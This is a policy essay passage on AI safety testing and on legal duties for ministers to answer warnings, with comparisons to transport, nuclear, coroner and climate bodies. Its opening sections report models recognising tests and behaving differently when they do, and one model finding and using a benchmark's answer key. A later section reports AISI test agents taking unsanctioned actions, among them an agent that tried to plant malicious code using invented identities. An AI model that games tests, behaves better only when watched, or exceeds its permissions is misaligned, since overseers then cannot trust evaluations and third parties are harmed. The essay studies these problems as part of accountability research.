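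Models other than GPT-6.2 Astra can also suspect that they are in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest did best.

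Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test when asked. Models may also recognize tests unprompted, but what they write is a poor guide to whether they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic's researchers looked inside a model for signs that it recognized a test. They found these signs in about 26% of the problems in a common coding benchmark and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

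The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the model's awareness of being tested without changing the task. When researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, it took more covert actions, and when they added such reasoning, it took fewer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases became more likely to misbehave after Anthropic steered it away from thoughts of being tested. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are in a test.

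*SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, has evidence for both views. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The model may have behaved better because it thought it was being tested, but the difference could also arise because blatantly hazardous tasks are both easier to recognise as tests and easier to refuse. In one episode the model reasoned that the "correct" response to a simulated test might be to refuse, then guessed that the testers wanted the task done, and did it. *SayDo* concludes that awareness did not systematically affect the outcomes.

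Models' recognition that they are being tested probably distorts some results, by an amount that varies between models and can't yet be corrected for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which even the direction of the effect varied. Sometimes recognition makes a test inconclusive. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Apollo Research could not get meaningful results on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of the tests. An official who hears that a test was inconclusive knows no more about the model than before, and shouldn't treat it as having passed.

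How much this matters depends on the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a test can still show that a model is able to do something, since the model did it, but may not show that the model does it rarely. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If being in a test lowers the rate of scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. They also prove that averaging more results can't reveal such a gap, so testers have to compare behaviour in test-like and ordinary settings.

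A high score can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it, so its score partly reflected a skill the testers weren't trying to measure. The software around a model also affects what it does. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same supporting software raised one model to the top score on one measure but left another model's score unchanged.

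The March test found that the model can help unskilled people attack water systems. If the testers watched volunteers do this with the model's help on realistic equipment, the model's awareness of the test hardly weakens the finding, and if the model was holding back, it is more dangerous than the result suggests. A minister has much less reason to trust a reassuring result about how a model behaves when nobody supervises it.

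### Judging the decision after the harm

Everyone who judges the minister after September will know that the attack happened. People who know an outcome often overestimate how likely it was and how easily others could have foreseen it, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski tested its effect on legal judgements with 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each watched a slide show, roughly half an hour long and voiced by actors, about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge through the winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would do $1 million of damage. They instructed the students to favour hiring the operator if they put the chance of a flood above 10% a year, the point at which the operator's cost equals the expected flood damage.

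Twenty-five of the students heard the evidence in a planning meeting set before any flood, and six (24%) chose to hire the operator. Another 26 heard almost the same evidence in a trial set after the city had gone without an operator and the river had flooded a bakery. Fifteen of them (58%) held the city liable. The last 25 saw the same trial with a warning from the judge about hindsight and a request to imagine how events might have gone differently. These additions made no detectable difference, and 14 students (56%) held the city liable.

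The experiment was small, and the students decided without a jury's discussion or an instruction on the burden of proof. A trial may also invite blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. Kamin and Rachlinski also suggest that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet, in which case the students at the trial might have judged the river's danger more accurately. But they were supposed to judge the city on what it could have known when it made its choice, and most of the students who had only that information chose as the city did.

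Judging officials by results is unfair to the careful and lets the careless off lightly. Suppose one minister receives a well-founded estimate that the chance of an attack within the year is 0.5%, does the calculation, records the reasons and leaves the model on sale, and then an attack happens. Another receives a letter putting the chance at 2% and throws it away. There is a 98% chance that the year passes without an attack and nobody asks the second minister about the letter. Ministers should answer for what they knew at the time and what they could have found out by asking. If they answered only for what they knew, they could defend themselves by leaving letters unopened. Legal tests of foreseeability depend on a similar question.

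Hindsight also affects what people count as a warning. After the attack, a line in an old technical report can look like an unmistakable alert, as happened with many of the sources on Rwanda. A dated record protects against this if it contains the testers' own words, their estimate of the risk and the minister's reasons. Asking early also protects against it, because a committee that questioned the minister in June would be judging the warning before the attack happened.

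## Why governments seldom make anyone answerable for inaction

A legal duty to answer the March letter within 30 days would have required little more than the minister's signature and some officials' time in the water-system case. Yet Britain, the United States and the European Union have created no such duty for AI findings. Politicians and scholars offer several explanations. Some of these are good arguments against requiring developers to submit models for testing or fix them, but they give little reason to let a minister leave a finding unanswered.

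### Blame goes to whoever has the duty

The American political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. A law naming the office that must answer AI warnings would win its sponsor little credit, since nobody can point to an attack that didn't happen. After an attack, though, journalists would know whom to question. The ministers who would have to propose the law are also the people it would most likely name.

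Christopher Hood, a British scholar of government, described in *The Blame Game* (2011) how officials protect themselves. They argue about what happened, choose policies that carry little risk of blame, and arrange organisations so that somebody else is formally responsible.

Britain has an arrangement of the last kind for AI, whether or not anyone intended it. In a February hearing, published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the MP Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who was responsible for ethical standards in the government's use of AI. He said that each department was responsible for its own, and that a digital service under another minister wrote shared standards. He didn't know what powers that service had to enforce them. He had not seen any single review of gaps in the law on AI, and he couldn't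 say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps.

This is weak evidence of blame avoidance, because Britain regulates most things sector by sector and Narayan may just have been honest about the limits of his job. But a warning about a general-purpose model could concern half a dozen departments, and each could reasonably expect another to deal with it. Burnham has since given the AI minister a seat in the Cabinet, as Narayan told an audience in October (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). Testers now have a more obvious person to write to, though he is still not required to reply.

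One of Weaver's own strategies, which he called "stop me before I kill again", suggests an answer. Politicians who use it give up discretion on purpose. A government that links pensions to prices by law, for example, no longer takes the blame each year for deciding what pensioners get. A duty to reply could protect ministers similarly. Under a duty with a deadline, the minister in the water-system case would have had to record why a 2% risk did or didn't justify spending £40 million, and could have produced those reasons after September. The duty would benefit careful ministers but not careless ones, who would be worse off. Ministers have also accepted duties to reply in other fields, so fear of blame makes such laws harder to pass but doesn't rule them out.

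### Voters reward relief more than prevention

The best evidence on what voters reward comes from American natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared votes in more than 3,000 counties in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the federal money each county had received for disaster relief and preparedness. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

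Federal spending was much what you would expect from those votes. Over roughly the same period, the federal government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief and about $195 million a year on preparedness.

In the water-system case, a minister who sent water tankers in September would get more thanks than one who had suspended the model in March. For the same reason, a law that makes ministers answer for failing to prevent harm would win few votes.

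Healy and Malhotra used spending records and election results rather than an experiment, so other differences between counties could explain part of the pattern. Preparedness spending also came to less than a dollar a year per American, so voters may have been unaware of it rather than indifferent to it. If so, publishing each warning and the minister's reply would help by giving voters something to judge.

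The British public may also care more about AI than American voters did about flood defences. In a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026), a speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as calling the government's approach to AI "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". That suggests stricter rules for AI companies would win votes, but it is much less clear whether making ministers answer letters would.

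### Testers rely on developers' goodwill

If a bad result could get a model banned, developers might stop showing AISI their models, and its testers would then find nothing. Narayan made a version of this argument to MPs in July, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had access to unreleased models by law. He added that Britain was the only such country that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that it had this access because AISI's staff were good at the work. Narayan didn't rule out a statute, but he thought anyone proposing one had to show that it would not endanger what he called a "very tenuous ability".

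His argument deserves weight. The companies do fix flaws that AISI finds, and if the law made Britain lose its access, ministers would no longer receive the warnings they were required to answer.

Narayan's opponents want a statutory right of access, which would make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. They can point out that testers who rely on developers' goodwill have not always had enough time. At the same hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard complained that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was too short. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee more detail on the tests. In September, British access stopped for 17 days at the request of the White House, although Britain had passed no law that could have antagonised developers.

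*Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November 2026 report, lists the lack of statutory access as one of ten gaps in Britain's framework. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

Even with a statutory right, a developer that disliked the condition could keep its newest model out of Britain, which accounts for only about 3% of the world economy. A milder option is to name developers that withhold models from testing, which an earlier Commons committee wanted the next government to do in 2024, according to Wired-Gov. This would put some pressure on developers without any new legal power over them.

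Parliament could create a right of access without making findings binding. Developers' goodwill also has less bearing on ministers' duties. A developer might fear that a minister who has to reply will be more likely to act, but the reply itself doesn't take a model off the market.

### The science is too young

Another argument is that tests of AI are too unreliable for the law to depend on. AISI's tests in July show the difficulty. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real software project and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. But AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking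 to see the most the models could do, and ordinary customers don't use the models that way.

A law that required a halt whenever a model misbehaved in more than 5% of runs would have required one after these tests, since 10 in 122 is about 8%. Halting might well have been the wrong decision, because nobody knows what the rate would be in ordinary use, and a slightly different test might have produced 3% or 15%.

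A duty to consider the finding requires much less certainty than a duty to act on it. A doctor shouldn't operate on the basis of an unclear scan, but shouldn't ignore it either. The minister could reply that the filters normally prevent what the test found, that officials have asked the developer for evidence, and that AISI will repeat the test with the filters on. That reply would be worth giving even if the finding later proved mistaken.

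The uncertainty does limit how many findings ministers can sensibly answer. If five alarms in six are false and each requires a considered reply, officials will soon give them all the same stock answer. So a duty to reply would need a threshold for which findings count, and testers would have to agree on it before the science is settled. Setting that threshold is a practical problem for whoever drafts the law, but a far smaller one than deciding when a test should stop a model.

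### Foreign developers and foreign rivals

British ministers now rely mainly on the argument that most developers are abroad. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this case most recently on BBC television on 6 December, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He warned that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). In September, the government used similar reasoning to reject an emergency "kill switch" for AI. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still get the model elsewhere (BBC report relayed by Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

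The facts behind this are mostly right. Even the Commons committee accepts that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, make most of the leading models. Losing access would hurt British security as well as business, because defenders use the strongest models to find and patch flaws in their own systems. Once a Chinese developer has released a model for anyone to download, no British minister can withdraw it.

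States routinely regulate foreign goods by setting conditions for their sale. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Some of a country's rivals may also have rules of their own, contrary to what is assumed in the claim that regulation will make it fall behind. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register many public services and pass a security assessment, although censorship is a large part of the purpose.

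The argument is also a poor reason for ministers to do nothing, because the less control Britain has over developers, the more its safety depends on how its own ministers respond to warnings. Narayan told MPs in July that Britain couldn't stop these models and therefore had to make itself harder to attack. If he is right, much of what a warning calls for is work that only British authorities can do. The minister in the water-system case could have told the water companies in March that unskilled attackers were about to become more dangerous, and could have made them check their control systems by June. No foreign company or government could have stopped the minister from doing either.

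### Secret findings

Secrecy makes it hard to hold anyone answerable. MPs, for example, had never heard of the March letter. Secrecy also reduces the demand for answerability, because it keeps voters and journalists from learning about such letters.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a published account of how a model breaks into water systems would help attackers. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that AISI shares its understanding of such risks with the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre. Those bodies can use the information without making it public.

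But a forum can read secrets without publishing them. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers, examines the work of the intelligence agencies in private and publishes reports without the sensitive parts. Congress has similar committees. Parliament might have to extend the British committee's remit to cover AISI's findings. Even without that change, the government could publish how many serious warnings it had received, how many had been answered and how long the answers took, without describing any of them. A report of one warning received and none answered would have been enough for MPs to start asking questions before September.

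### Britain's lapsed plan for compulsory testing

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" making the most powerful models. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* reports that Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, had outlined a statutory code that February. It would require companies to tell the government when they planned to build systems above a certain capability, to run safety tests and to share the results. The new government then began drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

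The bill never reached Parliament. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the laws the government wanted to pass that session, announced 37 bills. Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that none was about AI. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, left office that summer.

The six explanations fit this episode unevenly. When Labour made the promise in 2024, developers were just as foreign and the science was younger, so neither factor explains on its own why the party changed its mind. Voters don't explain it well either, since Labour evidently thought the promise wouldn't hurt it in an election.

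Several things had changed by 2026. AISI was getting models without a law, which made a law look less urgent. Narayan had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that the institute's access was unmatched and that he saw no reason to redesign it. His statement is probably the best public evidence of the government's thinking before the speech. The Trump administration had taken office and was hostile to binding rules on American AI companies. Starmer was also in serious political trouble, so he may not have wanted a quarrel with Washington or Silicon Valley. Lack of parliamentary time is a less convincing excuse, because the same speech included a bill to let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes.

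Under Burnham, ministers have kept the voluntary approach but emphasised different reasons for it. Narayan argued in July that Britain had good access without a law, but by December Reynolds was arguing that a law might lose Britain that access. By then the White House had shown how easily it could interrupt the voluntary access, which made Narayan's argument harder to make. Reynolds also maintained that no single country could pass effective rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

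Narayan is also cautious because laws need people able to enforce them. In his October speech, he argued that laws protecting child workers had achieved little before 1833 because the state had no means of enforcing them, and that even the four factory inspectors of 1833 were a start. This is a good argument for building AISI before writing detailed rules. But the Factory Act of 1833 gave the inspectors the right to enter mills, and AISI still has no equivalent right to examine models.

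He was less persuasive at Labour's conference a few weeks earlier, where he declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law stood in the way. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated English law. In any case, such a ban would not affect models that companies build in California and sell in Britain.

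### How a 90-day review became a 30-day request

On 21 May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of a draft order that included a 90-day review of new models before release, because he thought it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Twelve days later, on 2 June, he privately signed a version with a voluntary 30-day review.

Accounts differ on how strict the earlier text was. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90 days as mandatory and reports that the draft gave the government formal authority to evaluate models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports compulsory vetting only in an early, unsigned draft. The version Trump rejected in May may therefore already have been softer.

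AI companies objected that compulsory tests would slow them down, put them behind Chinese competitors and set a precedent for officials deciding what they could release. The Next Web considers these objections decisive. The objections and Trump's own words make fear of rivals the best-supported explanation of this episode. It's hard to know how much of that fear was about China. A company loses sales during a three-month delay whether or not a Chinese competitor benefits, and national competition is a more attractive argument to put to a president than lost revenue.

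Most of Britain's reasons don't apply in Washington. The leading American developers are within reach of American law, so the government doesn't depend on their goodwill as AISI does. The administration was also willing to use its power. In June, government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026). Over the summer, the White House began dictating who got early access to other models.

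Weaver and Hood would expect politicians who want control without blame to prefer this kind of informal influence to a formal procedure. But none of the officials involved has described their motives that way, and a president who simply dislikes regulation and likes making deals would have acted much the same.

Officials could also abuse informal power. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londono, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that giving officials a say over early access could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. His warning is a serious objection to giving officials more power over developers, and also a reason to make them explain how they use the power they have.

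American policy has moved a little since June. The White House and some leading companies published a joint commitment on frontier AI, which is again voluntary (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). On 9 October Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents with their models, and The Straits Times took this as a sign that his opposition to binding requirements was weakening. If it is, fear of rivals is not a permanent obstacle to such requirements.

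| Explanation | Britain's lapsed plan | The American order | Does it explain why no minister has to reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | Possible, but no direct evidence | Fits the preference for informal power; no direct evidence | Yes, probably best of the six |
| Voters overlook prevention | Weak: Labour campaigned on the promise | No evidence | Partly: few votes to win |
| Developers' goodwill | Strong: the AI minister's main reason | Weak: the government can compel American companies | Only slightly |
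| Immature science | Weak: the science was younger when Labour promised a law | No evidence | No: a reply needs little certainty |
| Foreign developers and rivals | Strong for ministers' reasons now, weaker for the change of mind | Strong on rivals: Trump's stated reason | No: the minister is at home |
| Secrecy | No sign that it mattered | No sign that it caused the change, though the tests are classified | Partly: outsiders don't know what to ask about |

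Both episodes were arguments about what developers should have to do. Kyle's outline put duties on companies, and neither account of the American drafts mentions anything an official would have had to do after a bad result. The evidence on why ministers don't have to respond to such results is therefore mostly indirect.

A simpler possibility is that hardly anyone has asked for a duty on ministers to answer AISI's findings. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of ten gaps includes access to models, incident reporting, a power to halt deployment and whistleblower protection. It does not include this duty, although the committee wants decisions about acceptable risk to rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Its members are backbench MPs, who would gain from such a duty and have no reason to fear blame under it. They may have left it out because people who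 worry about AI naturally think first about controlling the companies that make it.

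## Duties to reply to a warning by a deadline

A duty to reply legally obliges a person or office to state by a deadline what they will do about a warning, or why they will do nothing. Governments have used such duties for decades outside AI, and most work in roughly the same way. An expert body sends a recommendation to a named recipient. The recipient has a fixed number of days to accept it, accept part of it or refuse it, and must give reasons for refusing. Then somebody publishes both letters. Ministers can still turn the experts down, but they break the law if they don't answer. (British ministers also answer reports from parliamentary committees, though only convention requires it.)

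### Transport accidents in the United States

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It can't write safety rules, so it sends recommendations to people who can. A section of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to send the board a formal written reply to each one. The secretary must say whether he or she intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for what the department will do and reasons for what it won't. The board puts the recommendations and replies online. The section sets no penalty for a late or missing reply.

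A July 2026 order from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a reply to urgent recommendations within 30 days. Each agency in the department must name a liaison officer, meet the board's staff at least quarterly and report serious disagreements to the secretary's policy office. The order softens the third option the statute gives for a reply. Under the statute, that option is to refuse the recommendation, but under the order it is to "identify barriers" to adopting it, which lets an agency decline without explicitly saying so.

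NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* counts more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967. The board has closed 82% of them as acceptable, meaning that it was satisfied with what the recipient did. That is a good record for a body that can't order anyone to adopt its advice. But the figure covers recommendations to companies, states and trade associations as well as to the Secretary of Transportation. Some recommendations stay open for many years, and 1,143 were open on 30 September 2025.

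The 2025 figures don't show that the duty to reply helped. According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board closed 33 recommendations to the department and its agencies that year, 27 of them (82%) as acceptable. It closed 92 to everyone else, 86 of them (93%) as acceptable. The duty probably didn't cause the department's lower rate, since a federal rule for a whole industry is harder to make than a change to one company's manual. At the end of the year, another 186 recommendations to the department were open with a grade that *Aviation Recommendations*, a page from the pipeline regulator PHMSA, lists as "Open Unacceptable Response".

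Some of those disputes are old. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the Federal Railroad Administration had 102 open recommendations last autumn, a few of them from 1998. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) found that it had fully implemented a smaller share of its recommendations than any other regulator in the department. Three people died when a passenger train derailed in Montana in 2021. The NTSB partly blamed worn track, which an overworked inspector had probably missed, and criticised the railroad agency for having no rules on track replacement or inspectors' workloads. The board had recommended both kinds of rule after earlier accidents.

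A recipient can meet the deadline and still put off a decision, as happened in aviation. The NTSB has wanted aircraft to carry a cockpit display of nearby traffic, called ADS-B In, since 2008. The Air Current reports that after the board recommended it in 2021 for commuter and on-demand flights, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first replied that such equipment helped safety but that it preferred voluntary adoption. The NTSB wrote back in 2022 that this wasn't enough. The FAA took almost a year and a half to answer, and then refused. The statute's 90-day limit covers only the first reply, so the second had no statutory deadline.

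In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Neither aircraft had the full equipment. The rule the FAA had refused was for smaller operators, so it would not by itself have put the display in either cockpit. But the NTSB thinks the display might have given the pilots a better picture of the traffic around them.

The FAA's replies on that crash appeared in May 2026, on the last day of the 90-day window. The agency reported that it had dealt fully with seven of nearly three dozen recommendations and planned to do the same for more than half by the end of 2027. It wrote only that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" many others, in some cases with no timetable. Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, complained in July that the country was no closer to fixing many of the serious gaps. But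 the department can move quickly. The secretary acted immediately on the urgent recommendations that the board issued about the same airspace in March 2025, two months after the crash.

### Nuclear weapons plants

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the sites where the Department of Energy makes nuclear weapons and handles the waste. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that the board has no power to regulate or penalise the department. It does have an unusually demanding reply procedure, which the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out:

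1. The board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It then publishes the final recommendation. The secretary has 45 days, which the board can extend to 90, to accept or reject it in whole or in part.
3. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board must either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to committees in both houses of Congress.
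4. For anything the secretary accepts, a plan is due within 90 days, with a possible 45 more. The department has a year to carry it out, and the secretary must explain any longer delay to the same committees.

The transport statute lacks the third step, in which a secretary who still wants to refuse must do so again, after reading the board's answer and in front of Congress.

Even with no extensions, an accepted recommendation can take 530 days from the first draft to the finished work. The statute has a separate procedure for an "imminent or severe threat", in which the board writes to both the President and the secretary, and the President decides, but it sets no fixed number of days for this.

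The Library of Congress's *DNFSB*, a history of the board's first 20 years, describes the board's authority as "effectively action-forcing". More recent cases are mixed. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019) reported that in September 2019 the board insisted on a formal answer about safety at Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. The department accepted, and the board closed the matter in January 2025. Leone's *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety* (2019) reported that, also in September 2019, the department rejected a recommendation about tritium, a radioactive gas, at its Savannah River site. A third recommendation, from 2020, led to a final decision with reasons, which the department sent to Congress in October 2021 (Department of Energy, 2021). Its plan for carrying out the recommendation had 17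 milestones, and its May 2026 report lists delays to three of the promised documents (Department of Energy, 2026).

Lately the board has barely been able to start the procedure. It needs three of its five members to issue a recommendation, and it issued its last one in January 2024. It lost its quorum a year later. By October 2025 Patricia Lee was its only member (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025), and hers was still the only name on its letterhead in July 2026. GAO says that after a year without a quorum, the board can offer little more than non-binding advice. Its staff continue inspections, and before leaving, the previous acting chairman delegated to them the power to demand reports from the department (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). But a president can end the secretary's duty to reply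 by leaving the board's seats empty, without repealing any law.

The board has also had trouble getting information. It must tell Congress twice a year about any request that the secretary denied. In January 2026 it reported slow answers but no formal denials (DNFSB, 2026). Because a delay doesn't count as a denial, a department could withhold documents for months and the board would still have no denials to report. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) reported that by July the department was "still being very tight-fisted". The department says it handed over more than 3,000 documents in the 2025 financial year.

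### Coroners in England and Wales

Coroners investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If an investigation reveals something that could kill other people, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 requires the coroner to report it to anyone who may be able to act, such as a hospital, company or minister. The recipient must reply in writing within 56 days, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why they propose to do nothing. The Chief Coroner publishes most reports and replies.

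Recipients often ignore coroners' reports. Bolt Burdon Kemp's *Chief coroner’s new ‘badge of dishonour’ for failing organisations*, an article by a law firm, says that 47.8% of reports since July 2013 have a full published response. It suggests that this is partly because coroners have no power to compel a reply. Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports* cites research on maternal deaths in which 62% of the reports got no response.

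An unofficial dashboard, InquestIQ's *Recipient Scorecards*, breaks the figures down by recipient. It shows published replies from the Department of Health and Social Care to about 60% of 803 reports, from NHS England to 62% of 507, and from the prison and probation service to 78% of 166. The dashboard counts only replies on the judiciary's website, so coroners may hold some of the missing ones. All of these figures measure only whether a recipient replied, so a hospital that replied and changed nothing counts the same as one that replied and retrained its staff. DAC Beachcroft's *Prevention of future deaths reports in inquests* (2026), which looked at more than 300 reports on health and social care, found that coroners' concerns were rarely unique to the organisation that received them.

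Since January 2025 the Chief Coroner has named organisations that don't reply. The first list had 46 names, including at least one organisation that had replied, according to Clyde & Co's *Coroners seek new approach to encourage compliance with prevention of future death* (2025). The latest list, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026), came out on 30 June and includes NHS England. Being named is embarrassing, but probably less so for an organisation that is named repeatedly.

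### The Climate Change Committee

Under the Climate Change Act 2008, a committee of independent experts reports to Parliament each summer on whether Britain is cutting its emissions fast enough, and the government must lay a response before Parliament by 15 October. The Act sets no penalty for a poor response. Its main strength is that the committee judges each year whether the government has kept its previous promises.

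The Climate Change Committee's judgements are a better measure of government action than a count of replies. In 2024, after some fifteen years of government replies, the committee found credible plans for only a third of the emissions cuts needed to meet the 2030 target. British emissions had roughly halved since 1990, but cheaper renewables and the decline of coal would have cut them a good deal without any committee, so neither figure isolates the effect of the duty to reply.

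| Duty | Law | Deadline | Penalty for silence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Transportation to the NTSB | 49 U.S. Code § 1135 | 90 days; 30 if urgent, by departmental order | None stated | 82% of all recommendations since 1967 closed as acceptable, including those to recipients outside the department |
| Secretary of Energy to the nuclear safety board | 42 U.S. Code § 2286d | 45 days, extendable to 90 | None stated; reasons for a final refusal go to Congress | No overall rate; one accepted recommendation took over five years to close |
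| Anyone who gets a coroner's report | Coroners and Justice Act 2009 and 2013 regulations | 56 days | None; public list of names since 2025 | Full published response to 47.8% of reports |
| British government to the Climate Change Committee | Climate Change Act 2008 | 15 October each year | None in the Act | Annual responses; credible plans for a third of the 2030 cuts (2024) |

None of the four duties carries a real penalty, so penalties can't explain why some recipients answer more reliably than others, but follow-up may partly explain it. The NTSB has staff who grade replies and chase recipients, with 138 follow-up emails and calls in 2025, and it deals with the same few agencies every year. Coroners have written to more than 4,700 different organisations, and they have other deaths to investigate once an inquest ends.

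### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, killed six people, three of them children. Panels fitted under the windows during a refurbishment had helped the fire spread. On 28 March 2013, at the end of the inquests, the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to Eric Pickles, the secretary of state responsible for building regulations. Among other things, she recommended that his department review Approved Document B, the official guidance on fire safety in buildings. She wanted the guidance on how fire spreads over outside walls to be clear to people who refurbish old blocks.

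Pickles replied on 20 May, 53 days later and within the 56-day limit that already applied under the older rules. He wrote that research was under way and would lead to a new edition of the guidance in 2016–17. On paper this was a good reply, because it was on time, addressed the coroner's main point and gave a date for the new guidance.

Officials in the department seem to have given the letter little weight. One wrote in an email, later shown to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, that the department had a duty to respond to the coroner, "not kiss her backside". Officials commissioned research but let the review drag on. The department had still not published a new edition on 14 June 2017, when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people.

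The inquiry's final report, in September 2024, found that officials had treated the coroner's recommendations without urgency and had not clearly explained to Pickles what carrying them out would involve. It also found that the department had been so keen to cut regulation that it "ignored, delayed or disregarded" matters of life and death.

It's hard to know whether a prompt review would have saved Grenfell, because the inquiry also found that manufacturers had been dishonest about how their products burned, and clearer guidance might not have overcome that. But the timetable in Pickles's letter was too slow. Builders put the cladding on Grenfell in 2015 and 2016, so a new edition of the guidance published on schedule would have arrived around the time they finished or later. Nobody had the job of telling him in 2013 that his date was too late, or of asking in 2015 how the review was going.

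The inquiry recommended that the law require the government to keep a public record of recommendations from select committees, coroners and public inquiries, with the steps taken on each and the reasons for any refusal. The government would report on the record to Parliament every year. In February 2025 the government accepted all 58 of the inquiry's recommendations, 49 in full and nine in principle. For this one, it promised an online record of public inquiries' recommendations since 2024 but did not commit to legislation.

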